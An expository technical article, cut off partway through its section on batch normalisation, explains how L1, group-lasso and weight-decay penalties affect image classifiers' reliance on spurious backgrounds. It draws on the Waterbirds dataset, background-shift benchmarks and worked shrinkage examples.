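# How L1, group-lasso and weight-decay penalties affect spurious features in deep image classifiers

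## Spurious features, irrelevant features and what it means to suppress them

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels on a large set of example photographs. Objects often appear in typical surroundings, such as ducks on water and cows on grass. A network can therefore get many training images right by responding to the water, but it will then tend to fail on a duck in a field.

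Engineers usually train with a penalty, a term that grows with the size of the weights and so pushes them towards zero. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step. The group lasso keeps or removes weights in groups. All three simplify the network in some sense, so it seems reasonable to hope that they remove its reliance on backgrounds. Whether they do depends on how the background relates to the label and on what counts as removing that reliance.

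### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three pixels wide and three high. The network lays each filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products, then slides the filter along and repeats. The totals form a new grid, called a channel, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network commonly sets negative totals to zero and passes all the channels to the next layer, whose filters combine them in the same way. Early channels tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger things such as plumage or waves.

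ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that many experiments on this subject use, ends with 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells each. It averages every channel over its 49 cells and feeds the averages into a final linear layer. Leaving aside a constant, the score of class k is

score(k) = w(k,1)·a(1) + w(k,2)·a(2) + … + w(k,2048)·a(2048)

where a(c) is the average of channel c and w(k,c) is the weight from that channel to the class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

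Each a(c) is an average over positions, so we can regroup the sum by position instead of by channel. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use this to write a score as the sum of two parts, one from the cells that cover the object and one from the cells that cover its surroundings. The architecture treats contributions from the bird and the lake in the same way.

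The penalty enters during training, which searches for the weights θ that minimise

average loss on the training images + λ · penalty(θ)

The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in return for smaller weights. The usual value for ResNet-50 with a penalty on squared weights is λ = 0.0001. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that networks can still fit their training images almost perfectly at that strength.

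Only the loss depends on the images. The penalty is computed from the weights alone, so a weight that responds to water adds as much to it as an equally large weight that responds to a beak. If training with a penalty favours the beak, it must be because the beak reduces the loss more for a given size of weight.

### Core, spurious and irrelevant features

In a photograph of a duck in a bamboo forest, the shape of the duck's bill and feet is a core feature for telling waterbirds from landbirds. A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label in training and at test. If most landbirds in the training photographs are in forests and most waterbirds are on water, the bamboo is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. For this duck, it wrongly predicts "landbird". In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*,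 Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) call a feature spurious when it predicts the label but is not causally related to it.

Now suppose some of the photographs have an overcast sky, equally often for both kinds of bird. The overcast sky is then an irrelevant feature, because it is statistically unrelated to the label even in the training data.

Whether a background is spurious or irrelevant depends on the training set, so one cannot tell from a single image. The same bamboo would be irrelevant in a training set where half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds appeared in front of it.

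Background shift occurs when the backgrounds in the test set differ from those in training, or when their correlation with the labels changes. For example, the test set might be full of car parks, which appear in no training photograph, or it might contain the same lakes and forests as the training set but with half of the ducks now in forests.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which they could set the relation between background and label exactly. They took bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which includes the species and outline of every bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene photograph from the Places dataset. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the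 land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

With these proportions, average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on the background. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of images drawn in the training proportions but wrong on every waterbird on land. Those waterbirds make up about 1.2% of the training set, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way, by minimising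 the average loss (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% in the worst group, even though it had classified the training images perfectly in all four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise hold too few images for a stable estimate. They then weight the average accuracy by the training proportions. A researcher who chooses the penalty strength λ by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set is therefore using information that a practitioner may not have. Sagawa and colleagues expect the choice to be harder and noisier when the validation images are as skewed as the training images.

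In the training set of Waterbirds-100, a harsher variant, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Setpal and Liu measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on this variant at 98.7% when the test backgrounds matched the birds and 41.7%, which is worse than guessing, when they did not. When they split the scores by position, the background accounted for 46% of the total absolute contribution. That share is approximate because each cell of the 7 by 7 grid draws on a wide area of the image, so a "background" cell can carry some information about the bird.

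### Three meanings of "suppress"

The claim that a penalty suppresses an image's background can mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not establish the others.

Suppressing a feature can mean three things. *Zero weights* means that every weight multiplying a given input, either a pixel or a channel from the layer below, is exactly zero. A *silent channel* no longer responds to any image, so later layers receive nothing useful from it. *Background invariance* means that the prediction stays the same when the background is replaced and the object is left alone. One can check for zero weights and silent channels by inspecting the relevant parts of the network. Background invariance is a property of the whole network's behaviour, and it is what someone worried about background shift wants.

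A toy network shows the gap. Reduce an image to four numbers. Let b be +1 if the bird has webbed feet and −1 if it does not. Let u and v describe the left and right halves of the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. Let t be +1 for an overcast sky and −1 for a clear one. The network has three channels,

h₁ = b, h₂ = v, h₃ = 0

and it answers "waterbird" when s = h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ is positive.

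The network gives zero weight to the irrelevant feature t and to u, one half of the background, and one of its three channels, h₃, is inactive. A duck on water gets s = 1 + 2 = 3, but the same duck in a forest gets s = 1 − 2 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. The two halves of the background carry the same information, so dropping u loses nothing as long as v remains, and v is enough to outweigh the evidence of the feet.

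A prediction can also be invariant to the background without this kind of zeroing. Suppose channel b responds to the feet, channels u and v respond to the two halves of the background, and s = b + u − v. Both background channels have non-zero weights. But when a forest replaces the whole lake, u and v change by the same amount, so the changes cancel and the prediction depends only on the feet.

Something similar happens in full-sized networks. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 after ordinary training on Waterbirds, froze it, and refitted only the final linear layer on data where background and label are balanced. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. The refitting changed only the weights w(k,c) with which the last layer combines the channels. It changed no filters and silenced no channels, so the frozen network must already have held good information about the birds, even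 though its original answers relied on the background. A network trained with group DRO, which uses the loss of the worst group instead of the average, reached 90.0% after the same refitting. An accuracy of 91.1% is still some way from full invariance, but counting zero weights or silent channels would not have detected the improvement.

### How far pretrained networks rely on backgrounds

Waterbirds was designed to be an extreme case. Most classifiers in practical use are first trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the link between object and background is weaker and unplanned. Researchers measure how much ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds by editing the images.

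*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, an early group of test sets that separate foreground from background, and reported that an adversarially chosen background could fool models on 87.5% of images. Ordinary replacements reduce accuracy less than this worst case, and part of the reduction comes from the editing. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) applies the ImageNet-9 test to a recent image encoder trained on captioned pictures. A linear classifier on its features scored 96.96% on the original images, 91.01% when the new background came from another image of the same class, and 79.75% when it came from a random class. The first drop, about six points, is the effect of a new but fitting background, including the effect of cutting and pasting. The further drop of about eleven points is a better estimate of how much the link between background and class contributes to accuracy.

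The size and position of the object also matter. Objects in ImageNet mostly lie near the centre and fill about half of the frame, which makes the background less likely to dominate. To remove this advantage, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut out the rectangle around each object, filled the hole with an inpainting program, and pasted the object back at a side length of 56, 84 or 112 pixels on a background of 224 by 224, so that it covers a sixteenth, about a seventh or a quarter of the image. The object is in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one. These combinations give the twelve groups of Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50, which scores 80.2% on unedited images, and for ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network with a larger training set, which scores 85.9%.

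| Network | Object side (pixels) | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
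| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

The two backgrounds are best compared with the object at the same size and position. A random background lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 17 points when a centred object fills a quarter of the image, and by 34 points when it fills a sixteenth. ConvNeXt-Base is more accurate throughout, but it still loses 39 points for the smallest centred objects.

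A second version of the dataset shows dogs and turtles against backgrounds chosen from classes that a network can often recognise with the object removed, such as volleyball and bobsled. On these images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 35.6% for large centred objects, and to zero for the smallest objects in the corner.

These figures probably overstate the role of the background itself. The pasted rectangles include a margin of the original scene, which forms a visible frame on a different background, and small pasted objects differ from the networks' training images whatever the background. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all twelve groups, accuracy on the smallest centred objects rose to 62.3% on their own background and 54.6% on a random one. This reduced the gap from 34 points to 8, although the objects were the same size as before.

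Two newer studies edit the images more carefully. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out along their outlines and placed them on backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes. Accuracy fell in all 35 networks they tested, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related backgrounds, and the downward trend remained after they controlled for placement, size and the visibility of the pasted edge. The trend did not appear in the same form when they measured relatedness by word meanings instead of by the weights of trained classifiers, so "unrelated" here means unrelated according to those weights. With the object painted out, six representative networks still identified the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Placing objects on a plain background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. These results suggest that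 the networks rely mainly on the object but also use the background considerably.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the most damaging way of assigning eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object. Li excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than one per cent of the test images when each object was put back onto its own background. Fourteen classifiers from the other half passed this check on new photographs. Their mean accuracy was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the damaging one.

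The effect varied widely between objects, despite that modest average. In the half used to choose the assignment, a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with the same airplanes on plain grey, while clouds lowered it by 4. Accuracy on dogs stayed within about 2 points of its level on grey, whatever the background. Buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in the collection that supplied the objects, so unless ImageNet's airplane photographs are very different, the rarity of airplanes in front of buildings cannot fully explain the 51-point drop.

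## What each penalty does to the weights of one layer

If we freeze everything before the final linear layer of a network such as ResNet-50, that layer's inputs are fixed for each training image and only its weights can change. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and vary on the same scale, we can write down exactly what each penalty does to each weight. The inputs in a real network rarely meet these conditions, but training programs need the same formulas in general.

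### The three shrinkage rules

Suppose that each input x₁, …, xₙ has mean zero and mean square one over the training images, and let the loss be half the average squared error,

½ · average of (y − w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ)²

where y is the label, written as +1 or −1. Most classifiers use a different loss, but this one gives exact answers. When we multiply out the square, the products of two different inputs average to zero, which leaves

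constant + ½(w₁ − a₁)² + … + ½(wₙ − aₙ)²

where aⱼ is the average of xⱼ·y. Each weight now has its own small problem, and without a penalty the solution is w = a. The size of a measures how strongly the input goes with the label in the training data, and it can be as large for a lake as for a beak.

With the L2 penalty we minimise ½(w − a)² + ½λw². The slope of this expression is (w − a) + λw, which is zero at

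w = a / (1 + λ)

With the L1 penalty we minimise ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. For positive w the slope is w − a + λ, so the minimum is at a − λ if that is positive. A negative a gives the mirror image. If a lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at exactly zero. In one formula, known as soft-thresholding,

w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin (2006) developed in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, treats several weights together. Now a and w are lists of numbers, ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squares), and we minimise ½‖w − a‖² + λ‖w‖. Among all lists of a given length r, the one closest to a points in the same direction as a. Only r remains to be chosen, and it has to minimise ½(r − ‖a‖)² + λr. This is the L1 problem again, with solution r = max(‖a‖ − λ, 0). Rescaling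 a to that length gives

w = max(1 − λ/‖a‖, 0) · a

### A worked example

As an example, take a layer with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs. Without a penalty, the weights from A to the two outputs are 3 and 0.4, and those from B are 0.3 and 0.4. The weights from each input form a group, so removing a group removes that input, and λ is 0.6.

| Penalty | Weights from A | Weights from B |
|---|---|---|
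| None | (3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| L1 | (2.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| L2 | (1.875, 0.25) | (0.19, 0.25) |
| Group lasso | (2.41, 0.32) | (0, 0) |

L2 divides every weight by 1.6 and sets none of them to zero. The slope of its penalty is λw, which shrinks with the weight and reaches zero at w = 0. The loss still has slope −a there, so any non-zero a moves the weight away from zero. The L1 penalty keeps a slope of λ however small the weight is, so it holds the weight at zero when |a| is below λ.

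L1 removes A's smaller weight because 0.4 is below λ = 0.6. Group lasso keeps it because the length of the whole group, about 3.03, is above λ. It multiplies both weights by 1 − 0.6/3.03, or about 0.80. Small weights in any group that group lasso keeps shrink in proportion, as they would under L2. B's weight to the second output is also 0.4, but group lasso removes B's whole group because its length, 0.5, is below λ. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) note in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* that the group penalty behaves like L1 on the list of group lengths and does not promote zeros within a group.

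Group lasso can also keep an input that L1 would remove. If an input had weights (0.5, 0.5), L1 would set both to zero. Group lasso would only shrink them to about 0.08, because it applies its threshold to the length of the whole group, which is 0.71.

In this idealised layer, L2 shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. For a two-class classifier that answers by the sign of its score and has no constant term, dividing all the weights by 1.6 changes its confidence but not its decisions.

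When inputs vary on different scales, this can change which ones the layer relies on under each penalty. An input that varies half as much needs twice the weight to have the same effect on the score. That weight adds twice as much to an L1 or group lasso penalty and four times as much to an L2 penalty. All three penalties therefore push the layer to rely on inputs that vary more.

The contrast between L1 and L2 also appears in real data with correlated inputs. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced L1-penalised linear regression under the name "lasso" and used it to predict the logarithm of prostate-specific antigen, a substance in the blood, from eight clinical measurements of men with prostate cancer. Without a penalty, the three largest weights were 0.69, 0.32 and 0.23. The lasso subtracted a fairly even 0.13 to 0.16 from each, leaving 0.56, 0.16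 and 0.10, and set the other five weights to zero.

Tibshirani also explained the zeros geometrically. For two weights, we can replace the penalty with a limit on their size and minimise the loss within that limit. Limiting |w₁| + |w₂| gives a square standing on one corner. The contours of the loss are ellipses, and as they expand from the unpenalised solution they often meet the square first at a corner, where one of the weights is zero. Limiting w₁² + w₂² gives a circle, which has no corners, so the contours rarely meet it first at a point where a weight is exactly zero.

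### Many irrelevant inputs

An irrelevant input has an a of zero on average, but in a finite training set chance correlations make it slightly positive or negative. With N training images, its typical size is 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 images. Among 1,000 irrelevant inputs, the largest a will usually stay below 0.04, so an L1 penalty with λ = 0.04 usually removes all of them, while a core input with a = 0.5 keeps a weight of 0.46. L2 keeps all 1,000. Each of these weights is tiny, but together they shift the score by about 0.32 from one new image to the next, compared with 0.5 for the core input, and L2 shrinks both figures by the same factor. With a million irrelevant inputs, the threshold would only have to rise to about 0.055. (This rough calculation ignores chance correlations among the inputs themselves.)

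Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved two theorems about this difference. The first concerns L1-penalised logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that some predictor does well using only r of the n inputs. Ng showed that, with high probability, the L1-penalised classifier can get within any chosen margin of that predictor's expected loss, using a number of training examples that grows only logarithmically with n. This number depends at most polynomially on r, the size of the weights and the margin. The procedure he analysed chooses the penalty strength on held-out data, as practitioners do.

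The proof bounds the number of meaningfully different predictors the penalty allows. If each of the n inputs lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute weights add up to at most B, a finite list of predictors approximates all the allowed ones to within ε on the training data. The logarithm of the list's length is at most about (B²/ε²) · log(2n + 1). The number of examples sufficient to guarantee similar training and test losses for every predictor on the list grows with this logarithm, so it depends on n only through log(2n + 1).

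The second theorem applies to L2 and every other rotation-invariant learner. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test points together never changes its predictions. With two input features, for example, the points can be plotted on a sheet of paper, and turning the sheet changes their coordinates but not their labels or the distances between them.

If we rotate the input data, the best weights for L2-penalised logistic regression rotate with it. Rotating the data and weights together leaves every score unchanged, and it also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged because that sum is the squared length of the weight vector. L1 lacks this property. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. L1 therefore favours solutions that lie along the original axes, which use few inputs. Group lasso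 falls in between, since rotating the weights within one group leaves its penalty unchanged, but mixing weights from different groups generally does not.

Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem with n inputs in which a single input determines the label, but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to n. The proof starts from an older result that, for any learner, at least one two-class problem with n inputs and a flat boundary between the classes requires a number of examples proportional to n. The boundary in that problem may run at any angle, so the label may depend on all the inputs. Rotating the data can make the boundary perpendicular to the first axis, so that the label depends on the first input alone. A learner suited to sparse problems could exploit this, but a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before the rotation,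 so it needs just as many examples.

This theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often L2 does this badly. Ng tested the two penalties on artificial data with normally distributed inputs, using 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. Averaged over at least 100 repetitions, L1's error rate hardly changed as he added irrelevant inputs, while L2's quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. L1 also did clearly better when three inputs were relevant and when relevance fell exponentially from one input to the next.

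Ng lists multilayer neural networks among the rotation-invariant learners, provided that their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. This applies to a network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel, but not to a convolutional network, because a general rotation of the input space would mix pixels from opposite ends of the image, and a filter three pixels wide cannot combine pixels that far apart. The theorem does cover L2-penalised logistic regression on the 2,048 channel averages of a frozen ResNet-50.

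### Correlated inputs

If two inputs are exact copies of each other, the score depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. Suppose the loss is lowest when this sum is 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) then fit the data equally well and have the same L1 penalty, but their sums of squares are 4 and 2, so the L2 penalty is lower for the even split. Tibshirani credits Jerome Friedman with observing that ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, tends to equalise weights for this reason.

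When two inputs are nearly identical, small differences between them decide which one L1 keeps. Suppose that two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99, that their average products with the label are 0.60 and 0.59, and that λ = 0.1. Minimising the penalised squared error gives weights of (0.5, 0) under L1 and about (0.33, 0.24) under L2. Swapping the 0.60 and 0.59 changes the weights to (0, 0.5) under L1 and about (0.24, 0.33) under L2. With 200 training images, a difference of 0.01 could easily arise by chance. Which input L1 keeps may therefore depend on which images are in the training set, although the predictions would barely differ as long as the inputs stay this closely correlated.

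Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, describe how this instability affects stability selection, a common remedy that runs the lasso on many random resamples of the data and keeps the inputs it selects often. If the lasso picks a different member of a correlated group each time, none may be selected often enough, and the method then drops the whole group. Liu and Zhang also distinguish inputs that can truly replace each other from inputs whose correlation comes from how the data were collected. Dropping an input of the second kind may reduce accuracy when the correlation no longer holds. They argue that the standard variants of the lasso cannot tell the two cases apart.

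### Mixed penalties

The elastic net adds an L1 and an L2 penalty. Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, motivates it with two situations in which the lasso may do badly: highly correlated inputs, and many more inputs than observations. With strengths λ₁ for the L1 part and λ₂ for the L2 part, the rule for uncorrelated inputs is to soft-threshold and then divide,

w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ₁, 0) / (1 + λ₂)

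With both penalty strengths at 0.1, the two near-copies above get weights of about 0.28 and 0.19, so the elastic net keeps both. It would still remove an unrelated third input whose a is below 0.1.

The sparse group lasso adds an L1 penalty to the group lasso, so it can remove whole groups and also individual weights within the groups it keeps. It first soft-thresholds each weight, then shrinks what remains of each group. With a threshold of 0.3 in each step, the weights from input A in the earlier example become (2.40, 0.09) and both weights from B become zero. If A's smaller weight were 0.2, the L1 part would remove it and keep the larger one, whereas the plain group lasso would keep both.

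### Why gradient steps miss zero

Networks have no formula for the best weights, so training moves towards them in small steps. Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, write out the steps for a learning rate α, which sets their size. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w, and write the L2 penalty as ½λw². The updates are then

L2: w − αg − αλw

L1: w − αg − αλ · sign(w)

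Each L2 step shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction, which is called weight decay. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that fraction is 1/100,000. A weight that had no effect on the loss would take about 69,000 steps to halve, and would approach zero without reaching it.

The L1 step subtracts a fixed amount, so it can jump over zero. For A's smaller weight, a = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, so the best value is zero. The slope of the loss is w − 0.4. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a starting value of w = 0.03, the updates give 0.007, −0.014, 0.088, 0.059, 0.033, 0.010, −0.011 and 0.090. The weight keeps crossing zero and jumping back. A smaller learning rate narrows the range, but the weight would land exactly on zero only by coincidence.

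Training on small random batches of images makes this worse because the slope varies from batch to batch. Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* that this noise easily moves weights away from zero, so a naive L1 penalty does not always produce a compact model.

A proximal step avoids the problem by handling the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, v = w − αg, and then applies the shrinkage rule to v with αλ in place of λ. From w = 0.03, the gradient step gives 0.067, and soft-thresholding by 0.06 leaves 0.007. The next gradient step gives 0.046, which is below the threshold, so the weight becomes exactly zero. It stays at zero as long as the absolute slope of the loss there is at most λ.

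This works for correlated inputs and for other losses because each proximal step replaces the loss with an approximation around the current weights that curves equally in every direction and has no cross terms. This approximation has the same form as the squared error for uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs, so the same shrinkage rules solve it exactly. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) points out that switching from L1 to another penalty of this family only requires changing the shrinkage rule. For group lasso, the rule acts on whole groups with the threshold αλ.

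The alternative is to train with ordinary gradient steps and set small weights to zero afterwards. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this in *ℓ0 Regularized Structured Sparsity Convolutional Neural Networks*, which compared group lasso, sparse group lasso and other penalties on small image datasets. Their optimisers left most or all of the weights that should have been zero at small non-zero values. They therefore set every weight below 0.00001 in absolute value to zero, and removed a filter when the normalised sum of its absolute weights fell below the same limit. The share of zeros they report depends on that cut-off as well as on the penalty.

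## How weight decay can remove whole channels in a deep network

In the one-layer model above, an L2 penalty shrank every weight proportionally but set none to zero. With two or more layers, the same penalty can remove a whole channel.

### Two weights in a row

Take a single unit of a network. It adds up its inputs with weights w, adds a constant b and sets the total to zero if it is negative, a step known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). The next layer multiplies the result by an output weight v, so the unit contributes

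v · max(w·x + b, 0)

to the total there. In a convolutional network, w is a filter, the output of the ReLU is a channel, and v belongs to a filter in the next layer.

If we double w and b and halve v, the contribution stays the same for every input, because doubling a total before the ReLU also doubles it afterwards. But the penalty changes. Leaving b unpenalised, as many training programs do, and setting λ = 1, the L2 penalty on the unit is (v² + ‖w‖²)/2. With v = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1 this is 8.5. The rescaled unit, with v = 2 and ‖w‖ = 2, computes the same function with a penalty of 4. No other rescaling does better, since

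(v² + ‖w‖²)/2 = |v|‖w‖ + (|v| − ‖w‖)²/2

and rescaling never changes |v|‖w‖. The smallest possible penalty is therefore |v|‖w‖, and the unit reaches it when its input and output weights have equal length.

In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) describe the neural balance theorem. If a network minimises the loss plus the L2 penalty, every ReLU unit must be balanced, meaning that its input weights w and output weight v satisfy |v| = ‖w‖. Otherwise, rescaling the unit would lower the penalty without changing the loss. We can therefore replace the sum of squares, up to a constant factor, with the sum of |v|‖w‖ over all units without changing which functions minimise the objective. If we then move each unit's scale into its output weight, so that every ‖w‖ is 1, the penalty becomes the sum of the |v|. When a unit feeds several outputs, v is a vector and the penalty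 is the sum of the norms ‖v‖, which is a group lasso with one group per unit. According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version of the result appeared in 1998 but became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015.

A small example shows where the zeros come from. Ignore the ReLU, let w be a single number, and minimise

½(vw − a)² + ½λ(v² + w²)

In a balanced solution with v = w, the slope with respect to v is v(v² − a + λ). If a is below λ, the term in brackets is always positive, so the only minimum is at zero. If a is above λ, the product vw settles at a − λ. This is the same soft-thresholding rule that an L1 penalty gives. With a = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the product of two weights ends at zero, while a single weight under an L2 penalty would end at 0.5/1.6, or about 0.31.

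Under L2, a single weight stays away from zero because the penalty's pull fades as the weight shrinks, while the loss's pull does not. When two weights v and w are multiplied together, the loss pulls on v with strength a·w, where a is the strength of its pull on the product, so this pull fades too. Near zero, the weights therefore shrink if the penalty strength λ is larger than a and grow if it is smaller. When they shrink, each gradient step reduces them by a fraction of about α(λ − a), where α is the learning rate, so they approach zero without reaching it. Experimenters again need a cut-off to decide which units have been removed.

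Parhi and Nowak derive a similar penalty for deeper ReLU networks. It has a term ‖w‖‖v‖ for each hidden unit, and a larger λ again sets more of these terms to zero. Their theorem applies to the best solutions of the penalised problem, which training may not reach.

### Which inputs the surviving units use

The product |v|‖w‖ depends on the input weights only through their length, so rotating w leaves it unchanged, as with L2 in a single layer. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 on a bird's webbed feet. Adding a weight of 0.1 on an overcast sky, an irrelevant feature, increases ‖w‖ from 2 to 2.0025 and the penalty by about 0.1%. An L1 penalty on the same input weights would increase by 5%. Once a unit is worth keeping, small weights on irrelevant inputs barely increase the penalty. Weight decay can thus produce silent channels, but it does not favor zero weights on particular pixels. A pixel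 stops affecting the network completely only if every unit that takes it as input is removed.

An experiment in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) is consistent with this explanation, although its networks had no ReLU. They multiplied pairs of linear functions of the pixels, so each output was a weighted sum of squared responses to a set of pixel patterns. The paper estimated how many patterns mattered and how many pixels each main pattern used, with a measure that equals k for a list with k equal nonzero numbers and zeros elsewhere. Weight decay reduced the number of patterns that mattered but had little effect on the number of pixels in each. Adding random noise to the training images led to more patterns with fewer pixels in each.

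L2 can select individual inputs if each input has its own chain of weights. In a diagonal linear network with two layers, the score is the sum of uⱼvⱼxⱼ over the inputs, so each input has an effective weight uⱼvⱼ. The balancing argument applies to each input separately, and the smallest value of (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)/2 for a given product uⱼvⱼ is |uⱼvⱼ|. For a single task, an L2 penalty on the two layers is therefore equivalent to an L1 penalty on the effective weights, which brings the advantage that Ng proved for L1 when only a few inputs matter. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (Karpel, Evron and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equivalence to study networks that learn one task after another.

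With h layers, Karpel and colleagues obtain the penalty |w|^(2/h) for an effective weight w, if we divide the sum of squares by h. At h = 16, the penalty on a weight of 0.001 is 42% of the penalty on a weight of 1, while doubling a weight from 1 to 2 increases the penalty by only 9%. The penalty therefore strongly discourages small non-zero weights but hardly limits large ones.

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, criticise weight decay for a similar reason. In a ReLU network with 16 layers of weights, doubling all the weights of one layer doubles the output, ignoring bias terms. But if the weights are then rescaled between layers to minimise their overall norm without changing the output, that norm grows by only 4%. They conclude that weight decay is a poor way to limit the size of a deep network's function. Weight decay can still remove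 units, because a penalty can be nearly flat for large values and steep near zero.

Ordinary convolutional networks have no separate chain for each pixel, since every filter combines many inputs and is reused across the image. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds chains artificially by writing each weight as a power yᴷ and applying weight decay to y. This amounts to a penalty of |yᴷ|^(2/K) on the weight, which is again a power below one. Training becomes harder because the chain rule multiplies each gradient by yᴷ⁻¹, which is tiny when y is near zero. In the paper's example, where K is odd and the best value is y = 1, plain gradient steps that start from −1 never get past zero. Xu and colleagues therefore adapt the step size for each weight. They report much sparser ResNets than with an L1 penalty on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at similar test accuracy.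 But these zeros are in individual weights of a specially built network, and standard weight decay on a standard ResNet probably would not produce them.

### Whether training reaches a sparse solution

Balance does emerge during training, but slowly. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, trained by gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Training on the loss alone leaves the difference v² − ‖w‖² unchanged (here they count b as part of w and penalise it too). Weight decay shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, halving the difference would take about 35,000 steps.

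In their main experiment, they trained a network of 200 units on four points from a function that two ReLU units can represent. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, but its units still pointed in many directions. Over tens of thousands more passes, the units weakened and the active ones gathered around a few directions. By pass 80,000, the learned function was close to the target.

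Units with the same direction act as one, so the network had become simpler without reducing all but two units to zero. The penalty |v|‖w‖ allows this because its total does not depend on how identical units divide their strength, just as an L1 penalty does not depend on how duplicate inputs divide their weight. Counting silent channels could therefore miss some of the simplification from weight decay. The analysis covers neither many-dimensional inputs nor batch normalisation, so it is unclear how far it carries over to images.

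### Batch normalisation

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks apply batch normalisation between each filter and its ReLU. For each channel, this step subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

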